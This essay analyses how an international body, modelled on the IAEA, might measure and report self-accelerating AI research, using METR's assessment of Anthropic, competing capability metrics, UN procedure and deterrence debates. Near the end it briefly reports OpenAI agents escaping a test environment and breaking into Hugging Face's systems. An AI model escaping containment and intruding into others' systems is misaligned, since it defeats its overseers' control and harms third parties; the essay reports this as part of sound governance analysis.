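Between 12 August and 29 October, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic for roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

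METR's main public yardstick was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. METR found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

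The result depended heavily on choices in the analysis. Alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that confidential data on the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. An outside body that relied on public models might therefore see the change late or dismiss it.

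METR also had to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. By that estimate, if the pace had exactly doubled, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

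Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

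METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions matter most for the claim that AI caused the acceleration, because the public can see METR's estimate but not the reasons for it.

METR also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could cost it future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. IAEA inspectors also face refusals, but a state that turns them away may be breaching a treaty, while Anthropic was free to say no.

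### "Less than two" and "roughly two"

Anthropic had already published its own account of the acceleration in a risk report in August. Mowshowitz noted with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report* that much of the disclosure was voluntary. But METR, which had also read the private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration.

The disagreement concerned a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if a single model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline pace.

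Anthropic considers two things for the baseline: the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to speed up progress even more, so a single jump would not be enough.

In the public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private report was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added in the same report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

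METR's criticism is fair. The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but few readers would have guessed from it that Anthropic thought it might already have passed the threshold. A rule against false statements would not have prohibited this wording, so an agreement would have to require developers to report their central estimate and the range around it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

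METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

In the autumn Anthropic's public position changed within about two weeks:

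- 26 October: In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has occurred.
- 2 November: It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- 5 November: METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report.
- 9 November: In a technical document on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic writes that it does not consider this model to have met the threshold, but that it is uncertain.
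- 10 November: It announces in an amended filing that it has met the threshold. It bases this on its expectations for future models and on its "overall rate of progress", not on what its current models have shown.

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Under the policy, the company meets the threshold if it can "observe or expect" the doubling. This is sensible, since test scores improve only after the research behind them is finished. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, 118 days before the company announced that it had.

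A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected and when. An agreement that allowed findings based on forecasts would have to give inspectors the forecasts and the data behind them.

### How the findings would apply to Anthropic

Suppose a treaty had limited developers to twice their earlier pace. METR's estimate was 1.9, and if we treat its confidence interval as a rough guide to probability, there was about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure was above 2. The body could not have found that Anthropic had passed the limit on the balance of probabilities, the standard Carlson applies to nuclear cases. It also could not have verified that the limit held, so its only honest finding about the limit would have been that it was unable to verify compliance.

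A limit of 1.5 would have made the decision much easier, because 1.5 is the lower end of METR's interval. Negotiators who feared a doubling might therefore set the limit well below two, so that inspectors could establish a breach before the pace doubled. But other methods gave figures as low as 1.1, and a developer accused of a breach would cite them. The agreement would have to specify the index, the baseline and the models to be included before anyone knew whom the choice would favour.

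If the treaty had also required developers to supply data, the cancelled check on computing power could have counted as withholding data. The redactions would not have counted, because METR saw the evidence even though it could not publish it.

To show that research was accelerating *itself*, inspectors would also have to find that the pace was still rising, since a doubled pace could level off. If they estimated the pace at 1.7 times the baseline in one half-year and 2.1 times in the next, with measurements as uncertain as METR's, the ranges of the two estimates would overlap. The body might need another year to be confident of the trend. METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

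### From twice to ten times

Even people who agree on the facts can describe the same acceleration with very different numbers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

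1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Suppose each had contributed one unit of progress a year. To get from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, algorithms must contribute three units, so progress in algorithms has to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that progress grows with the square root of the researchers' work. Two to three times the progress then requires four to nine times the work.
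3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers would need an even larger boost to maintain it, perhaps about ten times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that it is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have reported informally. This agreement is only modest support, because METR found in earlier research on such surveys that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work.

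The same developer could thus have a twofold or tenfold speed-up, depending on whether an agreement defined speed-up by the progress of its models or the work of its researchers. The third step also matters for judging whether research is accelerating itself. If ideas keep getting harder to find, Anthropic can hold its new pace only if AI's contribution keeps growing. But this conclusion follows from Cotra's assumptions, and METR has not published measurements that confirm it.

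Counting output gives yet another number. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code a day as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), another METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, cautions that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Even so, his models all imply that AI coding tools more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

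### Shares, tasks and time horizons

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. The paper estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

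That share comes closest to the definition of self-accelerating research. But Anthropic used ratings from its own models to produce it, and someone has to decide when an AI system has "led" a piece of work. The share can also rise without much effect on the pace of research if AI takes over tasks that weren't slowing it down.

A developer could instead record how often AI agents finish the research tasks that people give them. This would be easier to audit, since inspectors could check a sample of the results. However, researchers will probably give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate could stay the same while AI contributed much more. Inspectors would therefore need results from a fixed set of tasks as well as the developer's daily records.

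METR's time horizons use such a set. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. An outside body can run the same test on models from every developer, and if time horizons began doubling faster, that would be a sign of acceleration. But a fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as models improve. According to The Decoder, METR's task set was unreliable above 16 hours when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, and METR had to start developing longer tasks. A treaty that named one set of tasks would soon be out of date, so the monitoring body would need the power to replace them without renegotiating the treaty.

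### Perplexity and Kaplan's objections

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training, and a lower score is better. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability *p* to the piece that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If *p* were always one quarter, the perplexity would be 4.

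Pachocki also published OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). One advantage of perplexity over a count of computing power is that it also falls when better algorithms get more out of the same machines.

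Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. Some of his evidence appears in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, which lists four OpenAI models:

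| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 score higher on the index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A body that watched only the loss would have concluded that Anthropic had made no progress.

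Kaplan also argues that developers can shift the number by changing how they organise training or format the test. And a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

The objection about reinforcement learning rules out using loss as the only measure. The objection about manipulation is weaker, because a developer could also tune its models to the tests behind the AECI. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not levels. This would matter little to a body looking for acceleration at a single developer, which would need only that developer's trend.

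Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A monitoring body would most need the last of these, which METR and Anthropic found very hard to measure.

### Looking for a gram of plutonium

None of the measures above has the advantages of weighing plutonium. A gram of plutonium is the same in every country, and inspectors can weigh it without assessing the skill of the reactor's engineers. The IAEA can also relate the amount to a danger, because eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

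Computing power is the closest equivalent to the nuclear material that IAEA inspectors track. Inspectors can count the specialised chips that AI research needs, which use a great deal of electricity. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. A body that tracked only that growth would have seen nothing unusual while the pace of research roughly doubled.

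The amount of computing power that matters also changes, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as they were in 1992. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after three years a developer could do eight times as much under a fixed limit on computing power. The limit would have to fall on a schedule, or the monitoring body would need authority to lower it.

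A more useful unit might be the computing power that a developer gives to AI systems doing research, because a self-accelerating developer would probably need more and more of it. Inspectors could add up the recorded jobs and compare the total with the capacity of the chips. Classifying the jobs would be difficult. An AI agent's repairs to faulty training software might count as research or as maintenance, and the developer would have an interest in calling them maintenance. The check that Anthropic cancelled would have shown how well outsiders can make a similar distinction, between work on capabilities and work on safety.

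Computing power is better suited to checking whether a developer's records are complete than to measuring how fast its research is going. A gap between the capacity of the developer's chips and the jobs it recorded could support a finding that it had withheld data. To judge the pace of research, inspectors would still need several measures of capability and would have to explain why they trusted some more than others.

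### What the proposals would require

The idea of an IAEA for AI became prominent in 2023. That May, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. Such an authority could find that a developer had refused an inspection or failed to meet a standard. It could find that research was accelerating too quickly only if a standard limited the pace of research.

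The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent the early creation of AI far more capable than people, published a draft international agreement in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track chips and check their use. It would also prohibit research that brought such AI closer or made the agreement harder to verify. These obligations would fall on states, and inspectors could find that a training run was too large without measuring acceleration. The ban on research would be much harder to enforce, because researchers can work on a promising idea without a data centre until they need to test it.

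The developers' own proposals would require less of governments. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Under Pachocki's related plan, as Kaplan describes it, each company could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. A monitoring body could check whether the company was keeping this commitment if the company let it, but the company would be free to withdraw the commitment. The limits also apply to how capable models become, not how quickly they improve, so a developer could accelerate sharply without crossing one.

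Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would provide much of the data needed for a finding, but again only with the company's consent. Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. This reluctance is understandable, since a developer that slowed down alone could fall behind its rivals, but it means that no one is obliged to take the strictest measures.

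The companies' existing thresholds would not give an international body a common limit. Google has separate thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research, and its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to FutureSearch. Anthropic has announced that it met its own threshold. Because each company wrote its own definition, the two statements do not show which company's research is accelerating faster.

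A national government could obtain better evidence without waiting for a treaty. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants Congress to see METR's full report. A subpoena would replace voluntary access with a legal duty to produce documents. But other governments would still have to rely on what the US government chose to tell them.

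## Taking an AI finding to governments

An AI monitoring body that found self-accelerating research at a developer would have to decide whom to tell, and in what order. The IAEA's procedure is one possible model, and an invented case shows how it might work. The case and its conclusions are inferences from IAEA practice. Arguments that others have made are attributed to them by name.

### From the analysts to the Security Council

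Suppose the United States, China and about thirty other states have signed a treaty. Each state must require its developers to send the monitoring body monthly records of their test scores, computing jobs and use of AI in research. No developer may progress at more than 1.5 times an agreed earlier pace. The records of an American developer then suggest that its models are improving at twice that earlier pace, mainly because AI systems are doing more of the research.

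At first, only a few analysts would know of the finding. They could look for harmless explanations, such as a new batch of chips or a change in how the developer scores its tests. But an analyst who knows of a breakthrough could also misuse the information by buying the developer's shares or taking a job with a rival, whereas a nuclear inspector who finds that uranium is missing cannot easily profit from it. The body's secrecy rules would have to cover both share trading and moves to rivals.

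The analysts then question the developer, which can tell from their questions what records attracted attention. An honest developer could correct a mistake within days, but one with something to hide could relabel research as maintenance, move work to a data centre that the body does not monitor, or delete logs. The body should therefore copy the logs before questioning the developer.

The IAEA addresses its letters to a state. Under the same practice, the US government would probably hear of the questions at about the same time as the developer and before any other government. It could order the developer to slow down, help it answer the questions, or decide that the acceleration was valuable and try to protect it.

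Next, the analysts tell the head of the body, who can ask for a second analysis, raise the matter privately with Washington, or go to the governing states. Private talks might bring the developer back under the limit without publicity. But the host government would also be the only government with the information for longer. If the head consulted a few other governments informally, as Directors General of the IAEA have done, those governments would gain an advantage by learning of the finding before the rest.

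When the head reports to the governing states, China learns that an American developer has doubled its pace. The governing states can make a finding and call on the United States to restore the limit, but any of them can also use the information for itself. A rival government could tell its developers to speed up, and its intelligence service would know which company's methods were worth stealing. Companies and investors would probably find out soon too, since the IAEA's confidential report on Iran reached the press within hours in November 2026.

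The Security Council would receive the report last. Its permanent members would almost certainly be among the governing states, so they would learn little new from it, though elected members outside the treaty would learn more. The Council could then debate the report, issue a statement or give a binding order.

In this sequence, every major rival gets the information before the Security Council, the only body that can give binding orders, hears the case. This matters less for nuclear safeguards, because a report that one state has hidden uranium gives few others a reason to start enriching within weeks. A report that AI had doubled the pace of research might give every developer a reason to try the same.

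### What a delay would cost

The Board postponed both its reports on Iran for months, and the Council took weeks to adopt a resolution after the first report on North Korea. AI models would change considerably in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time) are doubling about every 3.6 months.

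That is roughly 110 days, so a delay of *d* days multiplies the time horizon by 2^(*d*/110):

| Delay | Nuclear case | Doublings | Growth | An eight-hour time horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | North Korea, 1993: report to resolution | 0.4 | 1.3-fold | 10 hours |
| 133 days | Iran, 2005–06: finding to report | 1.2 | 2.3-fold | 19 hours |
| 454 days | Iran, 2025–26: finding to report | 4.1 | 18-fold | 140 hours |

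By the end of the longest delay, a model that could at first do a day's work would be completing tasks that take a skilled person three and a half working weeks.

This clock is an illustration, not a forecast of research speed. A model that can handle tasks 18 times as long does not do research 18 times as fast. The developer would still need people and computing power, which need not grow at the same rate.

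The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. With a doubling time 10 per cent shorter or longer, growth over 454 days would be between about 14-fold and 24-fold. The time horizons were less certain, since one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

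A more serious objection is that test tasks may be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If the doubling time for real research were twice as long, growth over 454 days would be about fourfold.

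The clock could also be too slow, because it is based on a steady rate of improvement, and the body would be giving its warning because that rate was rising.

The Council's 40 days would matter much less than a long postponement by the governing states. The Board normally meets every three months, and at METR's rate the time horizon would grow nearly 1.8-fold between meetings. The governing states of an AI body could postpone a report to leave time for negotiations, as the Board did with Iran, but by the next meeting their evidence would describe outdated models.

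### Whether the Council could act

The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and both countries can veto a Security Council resolution. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on binding measures under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore veto an order against an American developer.

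The IAEA's record offers no direct precedent, because its Board has never reported a permanent member of the Security Council. All six states it reported were non-nuclear-weapon states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The five permanent members accept safeguards only at facilities they choose to offer, so inspectors have no complete declaration to check. China and Russia have used their vetoes to protect Iran from an expert panel. A permanent member would probably protect one of its own companies at least as firmly.

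On 23 September 2026 France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibilities. This argument does not fully cover self-accelerating research, because a developer can speed up its research without giving anyone dangerous knowledge. To issue a binding order under Chapter VII, the Council would have to decide that the acceleration itself threatened peace.

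The American position is a larger obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also saw no justification for pausing AI development or restricting it through new global structures, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish report *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. A government with this view would probably not even join the treaty in the invented case.

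China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China gives up little by taking that position while the most capable models are American. It might change its position after a finding against a Chinese developer.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, gave the Council a reason to cooperate anyway. He described the danger as one that none of its members would choose and "that none can contain alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Losing control of an AI system would also endanger people in the country that built it. A host government that believed this might not want to use its veto.

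A host government that is a permanent member of the Council could stop the developer without the Council if it believed the warning, and could veto any order if it did not. The Council would therefore be most useful when a host government was willing to restrain its own developers only if its rivals did the same, because a single resolution could bind both sides.

States could also agree on the consequences in advance, as they did with snapback. A finding against a developer would automatically trigger a temporary limit on its computing power unless the Council voted to lift it, and any permanent member could veto that decision. The United States and China would have to accept this rule before knowing whose developer would break the treaty first. Each might accept it if it thought the other's developers were just as likely to be caught, but the American position in September suggests that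 this is unlikely to happen soon.

### What a warning could set off

A warning that led to no action could still do harm, because the developer might share less with the body afterwards. METR acknowledged this risk in its work at Anthropic. A treaty would make an open refusal to share information a breach, but it could list only some of a developer's records. The developer could keep supplying those and stop recording anything else, such as its own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its staff.

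Rivals might also speed up, since they could learn from a warning that research has accelerated and how the developer did it. The monitoring body could leave out the methods, much as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment, but it would still have to disclose the acceleration because that is what the warning is about.

A warning about self-accelerating AI research might make little difference to the leading companies, which are already trying to automate their research. Governments that had not taken the possibility seriously might react more strongly, for example by paying for more computing power.

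At the Council meeting, Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that he said the race resulted from the companies' own choices. Bengio is right that the companies could slow down together. But a company that slowed down alone would still risk losing its position, and a warning about a rival would make that risk seem greater.

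Anthropic's announcement on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research is a small test of whether such a warning leads rivals to race. Within three weeks, OpenAI had publicly called for limits on AI capabilities, which suggests that it did not want to race openly. But the public proposal does not show whether OpenAI also devoted more computing power to automating its research, and OpenAI may have been planning the proposal before Anthropic's announcement.

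The most serious risk is that another state uses the warning to justify force, as the United States did with the Board's 2025 finding on Iran. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an open attack on a data centre in either country would be far more dangerous for the attacker than attacking Iran was, and covert sabotage would be more likely.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state has cause for fear when a rival approaches AI far more capable than people, because the rival might use the system to dominate others or might lose control of it. They add that AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking data centres.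 Each power can therefore expect its rivals to disable an aggressive bid for dominance, which discourages it from making one.

They deny advocating attacks and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence, which described a danger in order to manage it. They argue that if states maintain the arrangement carefully, it can discourage destabilising AI projects and prevent escalation.

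*Against racing to AGI*, a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), is sympathetic to deterrence but cautious. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contains three main objections:

- Deterrence creates a risk of military escalation.
- Developers may learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.
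- Deterrence would probably slow AI progress and is unlikely to halt it permanently.

The second objection is the strongest, because developers have good reasons to improve security anyway, such as preventing model theft. The third matters less if the purpose is to gain time.

Even so, the paper treats deterrence as especially worth considering if there is substantive evidence that a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, is imminent. A frightened government could take a monitoring body's finding as such evidence and conclude that it had to act now, even if the body meant only to report that a developer had exceeded 1.5 times the baseline.

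Nuclear deterrence also had a clearer trigger than AI deterrence would have. A missile launch is a distinct event, while METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied widely depending on the method. Two governments could read the same report and disagree about whether anyone had crossed a threshold.

Good information might also prevent an attack. A government that relied on rumours could greatly overestimate its rival's progress, and an inspection could correct the mistake. This would work only if the government trusted the inspectors and wanted to avoid a conflict. The monitoring body could help by stating clearly what its evidence did not show and by leaving out the locations of data centres and other details useful to an attacker.

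### Notices, debates and incident channels

Under a provision like Article III.B.4 of the IAEA Statute, the monitoring body could notify the Council of an acceleration that raised security questions, whether or not the developer had broken a rule. If the treaty let the head of the body send such notices without a vote, all the governing states and the Council could receive them on the same day. Only the host government would then have a head start.

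This would suit self-accelerating research better than a formal finding, especially if states had not agreed on a limit. The body would find it hard to decide how often to use it. Governments would soon ignore the notices if it sent one for every uncertain rise in test scores, but everyone would treat a notice as an accusation if it sent only one every ten years.

A report for information only, like those on Romania and Libya, would be useful once a developer had slowed down. The developer in the invented case might accept one after returning to the limit. The Council would learn that self-acceleration had occurred, and the developer would avoid a dispute. But if the research was still speeding up, the Council might take "for information" to mean that no action was needed.

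The General Assembly has no veto, so the United States could not stop it from debating a warning. Many members would also be interested. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But the Assembly cannot order a developer to stop, and most of its members have no leading developer to restrain. Those members' influence would come mainly from what their governments and companies buy.

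UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to build on the UN's two existing AI institutions, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He told the Security Council on 24 November that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI and common methods for verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

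The United States and China have chosen a narrower route. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled talks for November, Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* for the Associated Press. Before the summit, their officials had discussed giving each other early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments used different names for the subject. An American statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents".

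Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel that carries only technical information and imposes no enforceable commitments. It would cover shared risks such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control, while clearly hostile acts by either state would be handled elsewhere. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* draws on the two countries' agreement on military safety at sea and concludes that such talks can last when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

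Self-acceleration does not fit easily into a channel for incidents. An incident usually leaves a victim and a trail of evidence. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc. A developer whose research is speeding up may have had no accident. The US government would also have little reason to tell China that an American company was pulling ahead. The channel might still be useful after a warning, if one government wanted to assure the other that it was not planning an attack.

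At the Council's September meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the capabilities of the most advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His proposal is closer to what an acceleration warning would need than incident reporting, which Altman and Bengio focused on more.

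### The host government

A developer's home government can act on the company directly, without a treaty or a UN vote. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two new Anthropic models that had raised security concerns. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries.

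Anthropic suspended the models for all users a day later. It could not check the nationality of so many people, so an order about foreigners in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by Alan Rozenshtein.

The department relaxed the order on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that adequate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models. The episode lasted 18 days, compared with 28 days for the Security Council's fastest resolution after a report from the IAEA's Board.

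The June order restricted who could use two finished models, out of concern about hacking rather than the pace of research. To slow self-accelerating research, a government would have to limit the developer's computing power or the developer's use of its own models. The order may have come close to limiting that use. Lutnick's letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, which implies that the original order had covered them. A longer ban could have prevented some of the company's research staff from using its best models.

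The legal basis was doubtful. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Under American law, letting a foreigner see controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. But the Commerce Department itself has said that potential access is not enough, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but it had no suitable category because in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created one.

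More broadly, Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Earlier in June, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government nevertheless created a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". An AI monitoring body that relied on the host government would need clearer rules to predict what its warning would lead to.

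The host government might also welcome the acceleration. President Trump delayed an earlier version of the executive order because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A government with that priority could respond to the warning in the invented case by protecting the developer or taking over its research for military use.

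If it did slow the developer down, other governments would have to take its word for that. China could presumably restrain its own companies just as quickly, but each government might wait for the other to go first. A monitoring body with access to developers in both countries could help by confirming to each government that the other country's developers had slowed down.
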